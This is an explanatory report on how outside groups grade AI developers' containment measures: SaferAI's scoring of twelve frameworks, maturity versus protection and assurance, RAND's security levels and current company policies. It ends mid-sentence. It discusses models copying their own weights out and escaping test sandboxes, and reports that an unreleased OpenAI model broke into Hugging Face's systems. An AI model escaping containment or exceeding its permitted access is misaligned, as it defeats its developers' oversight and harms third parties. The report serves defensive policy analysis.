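# Maturity levels for AI containment measures and the role of third-party certification

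## What containment measures are and why outsiders grade them

Containment measures are the security controls that keep an AI model inside its developer's systems. They mostly protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it and remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. The companies that build the most capable models say they protect their weights, and many have published policies describing how. Outside organisations now grade those policies, usually relying on what each company has chosen to publish. A certificate, by contrast, is a formal statement by an independent body that a company meets a named standard, within a stated scope and period.

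The main example of grading comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve developers against 65 criteria. It takes its terms from an earlier SaferAI paper, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which sorts protections into three kinds.

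Containment measures in that scheme are largely information security, such as extreme isolation of the storage that holds the weights, strict lists of permitted programs, and programmes to catch disloyal insiders. Deployment measures are safeguards against misuse by people who have access to the model, such as input and output filters, training to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring of use, and customer identity checks. Assurance processes are meant to give positive evidence that the model will not cause harm even though it is capable of it, for instance by examining its internal workings closely enough to detect deception. Campos and colleagues conceded that as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gives strong guarantees for large language models.

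Containment and deployment measures fail in different ways. A filter runs on the developer's servers, between the customer and the model, so a thief who runs stolen weights on his own machines bypasses it. A failure of containment therefore also removes much of the protection against misuse. But even perfect containment does not stop a paying customer from talking the model into helping him build a weapon. A developer that releases its weights for anyone to download gives up containment for that model. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an instalment of the International AI Safety Report, points out that people can then use and modify the model without the developer's oversight.

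### The test environment

Sandboxes are a borderline case of a containment measure. Developers test models in these walled-off computer systems, where a model can run programs or attack practice targets without affecting anything outside. The wall is meant to hold the model in at least as much as to keep thieves out.

The SaferAI texts do not define containment quite consistently. In the body of their study, Stelling and colleagues define it as security against "model theft or self-exfiltration", where self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights out. Their glossary mentions only unauthorised parties such as states and cybercriminals. Campos and colleagues use a broader definition, writing that where the risk is loss of control, containment "also includes containing an agentic AI model", meaning one that takes actions on its own.

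Containment should be read broadly enough to include the isolation of a test environment, since many of the controls that isolate a model also protect its weights from theft. A cap on outbound network traffic, for example, stops an intruder from carrying the weights away and also stops the model from sending them. Campos and colleagues also note that a loss of control could happen during training, before there are any customers for deployment measures to restrain. If a model breaks out of its test environment and tampers with someone else's computer, containment has failed even if the weights stayed where they were, because the same barrier would have had to stop the model from copying them out. Training a model not to attempt an escape changes the model rather than the barrier, so evidence that the training worked belongs with assurance.

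Amazon received the highest containment mark of the twelve developers, largely for nearly three pages of security detail, including named encryption standards. Encryption protects stored weights from theft but does little to stop a running model that has found an open network connection. A developer can therefore receive a high containment mark while publishing very little about its test environments.

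### How safety frameworks came about

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Companies use different names for it, including Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic), Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) and Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind). METR, a research organisation that studies how to evaluate AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first such policy appeared that September.

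At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which turned the practice of a few companies into a shared pledge. The British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), said that the signatories came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, and that those without a safety framework would publish one before the next summit, in France. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each framework would set out the thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" without mitigation, and each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep risks below them. The commitments covered containment from the start. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety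 commitments* lists safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights" among the promises.

Four more companies joined later. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, and METR counted twelve that December. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that had signed but not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

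### Why outsiders began to grade them

The earliest comparisons, made once a dozen policies existed, were inventories. METR's lists nine elements that recur across the policies and records which company has each. Eleven of the twelve policies contain something on the security of model weights (Naver's is the exception), and all twelve contain deployment safeguards. But an inventory treats a paragraph and a sentence alike. METR counts xAI among the eleven, while Stelling and colleagues gave it zero for containment because its framework states that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards" without describing them. Both entries are correct, but only the score reflects the missing detail, which is why grading is useful.

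Stelling and colleagues mention several earlier attempts at grading, namely the website AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings of October 2024, and a proposed rubric of seven criteria, marked A to F, that its inventors never applied. They argue that public grades are useful. If one company commits to a specific measure, its rivals will find it harder to call the measure impractical. Companies care about their reputation with recruits and regulators. Investors, and businesses that build on the models, want to know what risks they are taking on. Regulators have a more direct interest, since rules in the European Union and California now refer to the frameworks.

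SaferAI's earlier ratings drew on everything a company had published. The later study covers only the frameworks, on the grounds that a framework is a standing commitment while a research paper may describe something the company did once, and that including other publications would favor companies that publish a lot. This choice affects the results. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practice more widely, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

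Because the grades assess a company's written framework, a company with strong security and a thin document will score badly, and one with a good document and poor follow-through will score well. Stelling and colleagues concede both points, and illustrate the second with xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (the usual summary of a model's tests and limits) although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They respond that they grade practices a company ought to put in writing, so a low score means that the framework, as written, describes inadequate risk management. This justifies using the grades to judge whether the public can hold a company to anything, but not whether the weights are safe. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's practices are better or worse than its documents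 suggest.

These grades call for caution for two further reasons. SaferAI defined the ideal it grades companies against, and it helped write the framework of one of the twelve, the Emirati company G42, as the study discloses. The grades also go out of date quickly: Anthropic's is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### From risk tolerance to measures

Graders need some idea of what a complete containment policy includes. Campos and colleagues describe one as a series of parts, each of which is supposed to justify the next.

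It starts with a risk tolerance, the most risk that a developer will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity per unit of time. Where nobody can quantify the severity, a developer can for now describe a scenario and give its probability, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process. When they wrote, no developer had stated one in this form. They argue that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one in practice, because its choice of protections determines how much risk remains, but outsiders cannot tell what it is.

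The developer next sets a risk threshold. Nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly, so the developer picks an indicator it can measure, usually a capability of the model, and sets the value at which stronger protection becomes necessary. SaferAI calls this indicator a Key Risk Indicator (KRI). The value should come from a risk model, which describes step by step how harm would come about and gives each step a probability. For example, experts might estimate which hacking task a model would have to master before a criminal gang's chance of planting malware in a large company rose by ten percentage points.

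The third link is the containment threshold, the standard that all the containment measures together must meet once the model has crossed the risk threshold. SaferAI calls this a threshold on a Key Control Indicator (KCI). It sets how much protection is necessary before anyone decides which measures, such as locks, permissions and isolated machines, should provide it.

The risk model gives an estimate *R*(*k*, *c*), where *k* is the AI model's measured capability and *c* is the strength of containment, with everything else held fixed. The estimate rises with capability and falls with containment. If *T* is the tolerance, the containment threshold for a given *k* is the lowest *c* at which *R*(*k*, *c*) ≤ *T*. Any two of *T*, *k* and *c* determine the third. Campos and colleagues add that developers have few strong protections to choose from, so *c* is often a given and *k* is the quantity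 they can really vary. The formula then gives the most capable model a company can hold within its tolerance, using the security it has today.

### An invented case

Campos and colleagues illustrate the chain with a fictional example in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, requires a certain security level. Their wording of the tolerance is unclear, but Stelling and colleagues restate it as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The case below uses that tolerance and score, but its other figures are made up.

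Suppose the developer sees two ways its model could contribute to such damage. Customers might misuse it, or a well-funded criminal group might steal the weights. The developer allots half of its tolerance, 0.5% per year, to theft. Its experts think that if the model scores below 60% on the test, stolen weights would add almost nothing to what criminals can already do. If it scores 60%, they estimate a 10% chance that a group with the weights would cause $500 million of damage.

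The containment threshold is a 5% chance per year that such a group gets the weights, since 5% of 10% is 0.5%, the most risk allowed from theft. The developer estimates that its present security leaves that chance at 20%, which puts the risk at 2%, four times the limit. So before the model reaches 60%, the company moves the weights to isolated storage, requires two people to approve any access, and caps outbound traffic. It now estimates the chance of theft at 4% and the risk at 0.4%.

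This result applies only to that attacker and that AI model. A foreign intelligence service has more money and patience than a criminal group, so it needs a separate entry in the risk model, as does an AI model that might copy itself out. If the next AI model raises the chance of damage after a theft from 10% to 25%, the same 4% chance of theft produces a risk of 1%, twice the allotment, even if security hasn't changed.

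The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Nobody has good statistics on how often criminal groups steal the weights of advanced models. Campos and colleagues also admit that present methods cannot rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. Where a continuous measure isn't possible, they accept security levels, which describe the kind of attacker the defences should withstand. They also want companies to commit to pausing development if they cannot reach the required standard.

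Graders can examine such a policy for what the developer promises, what it has proven and who has checked, and SaferAI's criteria for containment measures follow the same division. In the invented case, a good promise names the 60% trigger, the 5% target and the measures that go with them. For proof, the developer must provide evidence, before the model crosses the risk threshold, that the measures will meet the standard. An estimate of 4% from the developer's own staff is weak evidence. The third criterion requires an outside examination and an explanation of how the company chose the examiners and what guarantees their independence. Amazon scored 90%, 50% and 0% on the three.

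## What a maturity level measures

Percentages such as Amazon's are maturity grades. They measure how fully a company has specified and justified a practice and how thoroughly it appears to carry it out. Maturity models are much older than AI safety. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2024) dates their use in technology management to the 1980s, with forerunners in the 1960s.

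The best-known early example is the Software Capability Maturity Model. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed it because the US Department of Defense wanted a way to judge its software contractors. It has five levels. At the first, a project's success depends on who is working on it. At the second, the organisation can repeat what worked last time. At the third, it follows a standard written process, at the fourth it measures that process, and at the fifth it uses the measurements to keep improving. Assessors examine how a company makes software, not the software itself, on the assumption that disciplined companies tend to write better programs.

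Others carried the approach into security and privacy. NIST, the American standards agency, describes four tiers of risk management. In a "partial" organisation, staff deal with risks ad hoc, often after something has gone wrong. In a "risk informed" one, they assess risks, but irregularly. In a "repeatable" one, they follow company-wide policies, and in an "adaptive" one, they revise their practices as threats and products change. According to Dotan and colleagues, NIST meant the tiers to help internal discussion, and expects each organisation to pick the tier that suits its goals instead of aiming for the highest.

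Maturity models for AI followed, many from technology companies. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) derives 24 dimensions of maturity from interviews and focus groups with over 90 specialists and practitioners. Dotan and colleagues object that models of this kind assume the path a large corporation would take. Microsoft's model puts the support of senior management at the last stage, whereas in a small firm the founder usually starts the work. One start-up told them it feared a poor grade because it had never written its working practices down as policy. Dotan and colleagues also think it matters who defines good governance, since large technology companies lobby regulators on the same question.

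### Maturity, protection and assurance

In discussions of AI security, "level" can refer to at least three different scales, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

- A maturity level grades how fully a company has specified, justified and carried out a practice.
- A protection level grades how capable an attacker the security is meant to withstand, as RAND's security levels for model weights do.
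- An assurance level grades how much confidence an outside check justifies, as a recent proposal called AI Assurance Levels does for audits.

A company can have a high maturity level and still give its model weights little protection against a capable attacker. Suppose it publishes a list of all its security controls, makes a manager responsible for each, tests them all every quarter and records the results, but designed the whole system to stop a lone hacker with a small budget. A competent auditor could find every control working as described and write a favorable report. That would raise the assurance level without making the weights any safer from a foreign intelligence service.

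SaferAI's rubric would mostly miss this problem. Its criteria for proof and outside verification compare a company's measures with the containment threshold the company has set, so a low threshold is easy to meet. A company with a low threshold should lose marks on a different criterion, which requires it to show that its thresholds keep risk below its tolerance. But that is one criterion among 65, and nine of the twelve developers already scored 10% or less on it.

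A company might announce in a single sentence, without giving details, that its security would defeat the most capable intelligence services in the world. It claims the highest possible protection level, but its maturity is low because it has described no measures, and its assurance level is zero because it has let nobody in to check. If it then publishes two hundred pages of detail, its maturity grade may rise a long way, but its assurance level stays at zero and outsiders still don't know which attackers its security could stop.

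| | Maturity | Protection | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough security against weak attackers | High | Low | High if a good auditor has examined it |
| One-sentence claim of very strong security | Low | High claim, true level unknown | None |
| The same claim with two hundred pages of detail | Possibly high | High claim, true level unknown | None |

SaferAI's percentages mainly measure maturity, but they also reflect a little assurance because some criteria give companies credit for bringing in outside examiners. Combining the two gives a fuller picture of a framework, though two companies may get the same percentage for different reasons.

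### SaferAI's seven grades

For each criterion, Stelling and colleagues award one of seven marks. The examples below come from their study.

| Grade | What the framework must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice | All twelve developers, on a promise to let outside evaluators report without interference |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail | Google DeepMind, on risk tolerance, for "heightened risk of severe harm" with no definition of the terms |
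| 25% | Signs that the company has begun to think about implementation, with sparse detail | OpenAI, on speaking up, for a whistleblower policy with no promise against retaliation |
| 50% | A structured approach and partial implementation, with important gaps | xAI, on risk tolerance, for a figure covering misuse (over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but nothing for loss of control |
| 75% | Substantial detail and apparently thorough implementation, with minor gaps | Microsoft, on risk ownership, for giving the responsibility to designated senior executives |
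| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including edge cases, and apparently complete and mature implementation | Naver, on how often it evaluates models, for every three months or whenever performance grows sixfold |
| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect | Anthropic, also on how often it evaluates, for setting intervals in both time and computing power |

The definitions refer to implementation, but the graders read only the frameworks, so a score of 90% means that the text describes a complete practice. "We may consider" earns less than "we will", because a framework is supposed to let outsiders examine a company's plans before the danger arrives, and a company that only promises to consider something has left its plans undecided. On some criteria a company can take either of two routes and receive the higher of the two marks, so it can get full credit for robust evaluation by outsiders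 even if its own evaluations are weak.

From bottom to top, the steps between grades are 10, 15, 25, 25, 15 and 10 points. Stelling and colleagues explain that the steps are finer at the ends because distinguishing absence from minimal presence takes more precision than distinguishing two middling efforts. That makes sense at the bottom, where a grader can check whether a document mentions a practice at all. The line between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed" is more a matter of opinion, and they admit that it is not always sharp. They give no separate reason for the fine steps at the top. One plausible use is to let a grader award 90% for excellent work without implying that it can't be improved. In practice, most grades fall near the bottom of the scale.

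### The study of twelve frameworks

The study scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, for 780 scores in total. For each score, it provides supporting quotations, the grader's reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Together these come to more than 100,000 words of commentary on about 100 pages of frameworks. Every criterion has its own checklist and weight. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (which includes containment), and governance.

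One researcher scored three of the dimensions and a second scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, checking that the reasons were sound and that the graders had treated the twelve companies alike. When a company changed its framework during the study, the team rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency. Because the reviewers were correcting existing scores, the procedure reduces disagreement but doesn't measure how much two people would have differed if each had scored independently.

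The overall scores are low. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%, and no company reached 50% in any of the four dimensions. Stelling and colleagues say they set an aspirational standard, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their methods. They also say that low scores may be natural in a young field.

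The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best practice of any of the twelve companies on every criterion. It is 51%, almost three times the median. Some company has already put each of those practices in writing, which is a useful answer to anyone who says the standard is impossible. The gap is widest in governance, where the peer ceiling is 75% and the median company scores 20%. Companies could close much of that gap without any new science, for instance by appointing a risk committee or an executive responsible for risk.

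The 51% is probably somewhat too low. For risk analysis and evaluation, the study's tables give the composite 28%, the same as OpenAI's own score. But a composite of the best marks should be higher than OpenAI's score, because Google DeepMind scored 50% for justifying its thresholds and OpenAI scored only 25%. The text of the same chapter gives 30% for the composite and has Meta, not OpenAI, in the lead. The discrepancy is small, but larger than the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI overall.

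### SaferAI's 2024 ratings and the A to F rubric

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, used a scale from 0 to 5. Its summary, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, defines 0 as non-existent risk management and anything above 4 as strong. SaferAI rated containment as part of risk mitigation, along with deployment measures and assurance. It left out governance because governance influences everything else in the ratings, so including it might count the same strengths twice. TIME reported that Anthropic scored 2.2, labelled "moderate", and xAI scored 0. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak".

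Between its two exercises, SaferAI changed the scale, added governance and stopped counting publications other than the frameworks. Anthropic's earlier 2.2 out of 5 (44%) and later 34% therefore can't be read as a ten-point decline. xAI's rise from 0 to 16% is just as hard to interpret.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes letter grades instead. Graders would mark a framework on seven criteria, including how likely it is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it, how well it allows for uncertainty, and whether third parties scrutinise it. Each grade combines three judgements: how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort matches the stakes.

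An A means that the framework fully satisfies the criterion, further improvement would be marginal, and the effort clearly matches the stakes. A B means that the framework mostly satisfies the criterion, needs only minor improvements, and appears to match the stakes. A C means that it satisfies the core of the criterion but needs notable improvements, and the effort falls just short of matching the stakes. A D means that it partly satisfies the criterion and needs major improvements, and the effort does not match the stakes. An E means that significant weaknesses cast doubt on the whole framework, and an F means that almost every part needs work.

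The letter grades depend partly on the stakes, so the same framework could earn a B for a weak model and a D for a dangerous one. SaferAI's scale does not account for the stakes in this way. The letter grades would also work better for the company that guards its weights only against a lone hacker. Its framework would score poorly for credibility, since following it exactly would still leave the weights exposed to serious attackers.

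The drawback is that graders must make harder judgements. Alaga and colleagues warn that few people have the expertise, that the criteria are difficult to measure objectively, and that a company can learn from a poor grade what to improve but not how. They expect graders to have particular trouble separating the middle tiers, where SaferAI uses its widest steps. Stelling and colleagues similarly complain that broad criteria such as "robustness" leave open which practices would satisfy them. They expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to do well on the broader rubrics too. That may usually be true, but the example of the lone-hacker company shows how it could be false.

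### Whether the percentages measure anything

SaferAI's seven grades are ordered categories. A grade of 50% is better than 25%, but not necessarily twice as good, and the step from 25% to 50% is not necessarily worth as much as the step from 50% to 75%. A weighted average of the grades is meaningful only if equal differences between them represent equal improvements.

The spacing between grades can change which company ranks higher. In a hypothetical example with three equally weighted criteria, Company A scores 75%, 0% and 0%, an average of 25%, and Company B scores 25%, 25% and 10%, an average of 20%, so A is ahead. Numbering the seven grades from 0 to 6 keeps them in the same order but spaces them evenly. Company A then has 4, 0 and 0, an average of 1.33, and B has 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67. B is now ahead, although neither company has changed its framework. The choice of spacing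 could plausibly change the order of two companies as close as Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is much less likely to put Cohere above either of them.

Averages also let strength in one area hide weakness in another. Meta ranks above Amazon overall, 21% to 18%, even though it scored 10% for containment and Amazon scored 74%. A reader interested in the security of model weights needs the scores on the containment criteria, not the overall score.

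The practice is common nonetheless. In the maturity model of Dotan and colleagues, evaluators rate each activity high, medium or low on three measures, then convert the ratings into a score from 1 to 5. An activity that is high on two measures and low on the third gets a 3, the same as one that is medium on all three. The scores are then averaged, although Dotan and colleagues expect that organisations might not know how to interpret the result. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, assigns numbers to letter grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2024), from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

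*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* advises against a single overall grade because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise for straight As elsewhere. For readers who still want a total, it suggests multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that a company that scores close to zero in one category also scores close to zero overall. The formula also multiplies each score by a weight, but this would not affect the ranking because it changes every company's total by the same factor. The weights would have to be exponents to change the ranking.

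Stelling and colleagues list three limitations. One of them, under the heading "We Assess Presence of Commitments, Not Quality", is arguably more serious than averaging, which they do not list. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds but set them so high that a dangerous model never triggers them. It could also promise a third-party audit and hire an auditor who lacks the skill or independence to find anything. Stelling and colleagues say their method cannot detect this because judging quality would take internal documents and data on whether the protections work, which outsiders do not have.

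That is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't fit well with the wording of the scale, where 90% is supposed to show "mastery of the subject" and a "robust" implementation. Companies could also game the score. Dotan and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target, and admit that it applies to their own model. A company that wants a better grade from SaferAI can see suggested improvements for every criterion, and writing them into its framework takes far less work than acting on them. Some companies may then feel bound by what they have written, as SaferAI hopes, but their scores would rise whether or not they did.

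### When raters disagree

Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about a passage, so besides the cross-review, they publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score to let readers reach their own conclusions. Dotan and colleagues go further and call subjectivity "a feature, not a bug", because their scores are meant to convey a judgement and the reasons for it. They still expect "vast variations" between evaluators under their current guidelines.

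Alaga and colleagues propose three ways to handle the problem. Graders could survey independent experts, preferably more than 20, and report both the average grade and how widely the grades vary. They could run a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, see one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them and then revise their grades. Some experts may, however, shift their grades towards those of the most prominent participant. Or auditors could apply the rubric with access to confidential documents and staff. A survey would be the cheapest way to estimate the margin of error in grades like SaferAI's.

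The gap between SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's marks for Meta is mostly of a different kind. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's better mark to its explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, and say that Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They consider the assessments complementary because each measures something different. This is convincing up to a point, but it means that readers learn very little from a headline such as "Meta scores 21% on safety" unless they know what the rater was grading.

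Before the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, researchers compared companies' statements with a list of safety practices from the British government. Google DeepMind scored 75% in the review, which is on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, although the company had not yet published a safety framework. SaferAI later gave the company 20%, after it had published one.

The Summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades companies as a whole. Axios reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, relying mostly on public material and on a survey that five companies answered. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led five of the six categories, while OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta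 rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

The index and SaferAI's study both rank Anthropic and OpenAI as the top two, even though the index's reviewers considered far more than the frameworks. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the two organisations had worked independently. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a scoring sheet for the previous summer's index, contains criteria that closely match SaferAI's in numbering and wording, including the containment thresholds. If those criteria leave something out, both raters may have missed it.

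## How a containment threshold is set

A containment threshold should specify a result, such as "criminals have at most a 5% chance per year of stealing the weights", and leave the choice of tools open. A company can install every tool on a list, such as encryption and two-person approval for access, and still lose the weights, because attackers look for whatever the list left out. Lists also go out of date. Anthropic used to specify the controls that future, more capable models would need. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026) calls such lists "overly rigid" and focuses on the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

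The advantage of lists is that an inspector can check whether a company encrypts its weights, whereas the 5% is an estimate. A policy therefore needs both a result and the measures meant to achieve it, and SaferAI grades the two separately. OpenAI scored 40% for its containment measures because it had described the controls for its "High" capability level in detail. It scored only 10% for its threshold, the lowest mark Stelling and colleagues report, because it did not state what would count as sufficient. Stelling and colleagues don't always separate the two, however. Meta scored 75% for its thresholds, and their example is a rule that only a small number of experts may have access to its most dangerous models. That rule is a measure, and it doesn't specify which attackers could still get in.

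G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, received the highest mark for a qualitative threshold, 90%. G42 ties its security to capability levels, and one of its standards is that a malicious individual or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, should be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights. The standard specifies the attackers and the outcome, but a measurable threshold would also specify a maximum probability of theft and a period. Without these, "highly unlikely" could mean one chance in ten over the model's lifetime or one in a thousand per year. Only two of the twelve developers scored above zero for quantitative containment thresholds. One was Google DeepMind, which scored 50% because it matched its capability thresholds to a published scale of security levels.

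### RAND's five security levels

That scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The scale's levels are based on these kinds of attacker.

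| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | What reaching it involves |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Good ordinary corporate security |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Controls that stop anyone reaching the weights alone, hardened infrastructure, barriers to data leaving |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | Isolated weights, stronger data-centre security, fewer points of attack |
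| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies | Data-centre standards written specifically for AI, still in development in 2026 |

The measures given for SL3 and SL4 come from Google's summary in its own framework, which is easier to follow than RAND's long benchmarks. Some companies are still far from meeting these levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, but expects this to become less common.

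RAND's levels are only partly measurable because they specify the attacker quite carefully but give the chance of success in words. The claim is weaker still at SL5, which the abstract of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes as a level that "could plausibly thwart" the attacker. Suppose this means that a top-priority attempt has at most a 20% chance of success over two years, or about 11% per year. If stolen weights brought a 10% chance of $500 million in damage, the risk of that damage during such an attempt would be about 1.1% per year, which exceeds the 1% tolerance in the invented case above. Even the highest level therefore does not guarantee an acceptable risk, because the risk also depends on what the model can do.

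The *SL5 Standard*, in its first revision, attempts to turn RAND's top level into requirements for AI data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level, which suggests that he does not expect companies to reach it alone. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scale beyond weights to the techniques and know-how behind a model, with 44 attack vectors and five levels of its own. Such insights are harder to contain because an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. A threshold that covers only the weights therefore does not address the risk that a rival learns how to train a similar model.

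### What the developers require now

Google has kept using RAND's scale since SaferAI graded it. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets five capability thresholds and recommends a security level for each.

| What the model can do | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
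| Help substantially with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ |
| Change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, at a scale that causes severe harm | 2+ |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 |

Google created Level 2+ by adding defences against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. These defences include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this raised the company's standard for misuse risks.

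Unlike most developers, Google gives a reason for each level, and the reasons are specific enough to dispute. For weapons, it reasons that the people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. But they could still get the model if a state agency stole the weights and leaked them, and Google itself lists a leak among the dangers. For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but it expects automated defences to reduce the damage and concludes that the harm higher security would do to innovation is probably not justified. That may be right, but it means accepting the risk of theft by a state, which Google does not quantify.

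Google also says it follows the goals of RAND's levels rather than the concrete measures RAND lists as benchmarks. This is reasonable, because RAND never meant the benchmarks as a compliance standard. But an outsider then has neither a probability nor a fixed list to check, which makes the 50% for quantitative thresholds look generous if applied to the current version.

SaferAI graded Anthropic on version 2.2 of its policy, which grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and marked the company down for setting no containment threshold for ASL-4. The current version has a different structure. For each capability threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

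At the lowest threshold, a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, and expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry. At the next threshold, a model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, but commits only to applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic again recommends something like SL4 for the industry, along with controls on malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Its own plan at that point includes ambitious security research projects and comprehensive logs of AI development, but it does not promise to reach SL4.

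Anthropic's policy is hard to grade as a containment threshold. The industry recommendations describe results and often name the attackers, as SaferAI wants, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to them on its own. The commitments it does make are firmer but much less demanding.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and, above it, Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published in response, points out that High capability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls but that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical. The omission became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time in *Path to Astra*. The model, Astra, received that designation because, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit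 them without a person guiding each step.

By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August, after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes sandboxes for models in research and close monitoring for models in internal use. These are types of measures, and a threshold would also specify how reliably a sandbox must hold and how capable a model it must contain.

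RAND's levels are only partly suited to that last question, since they rank human attackers. Google acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale for the dangers of AI research and misaligned models, and says it uses the scale for them because it knows of no more useful reference. A model inside the developer's network has some of an insider's advantages and can try many more approaches in a day than a human employee. A company could reach SL3 against criminals without knowing whether its sandboxes would contain such a model.

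### Attackers left out of scope

When a developer sets a threshold, it also decides which attackers to ignore. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that SaferAI graded did not require ASL-3 security to stop state programmes that target the company specifically. It also widened an exclusion for insiders. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government, willingly or not. From May 2025 it excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The exclusion remains important because Anthropic still uses ASL-3 protections as its baseline.

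A little arithmetic helps to judge when an exclusion is reasonable. Let *pᵢ* be the chance per year that attacker *i* steals the weights, given the present security, and *hᵢ* the chance that such a theft leads to the harm in question. For small probabilities, the yearly risk from theft is roughly

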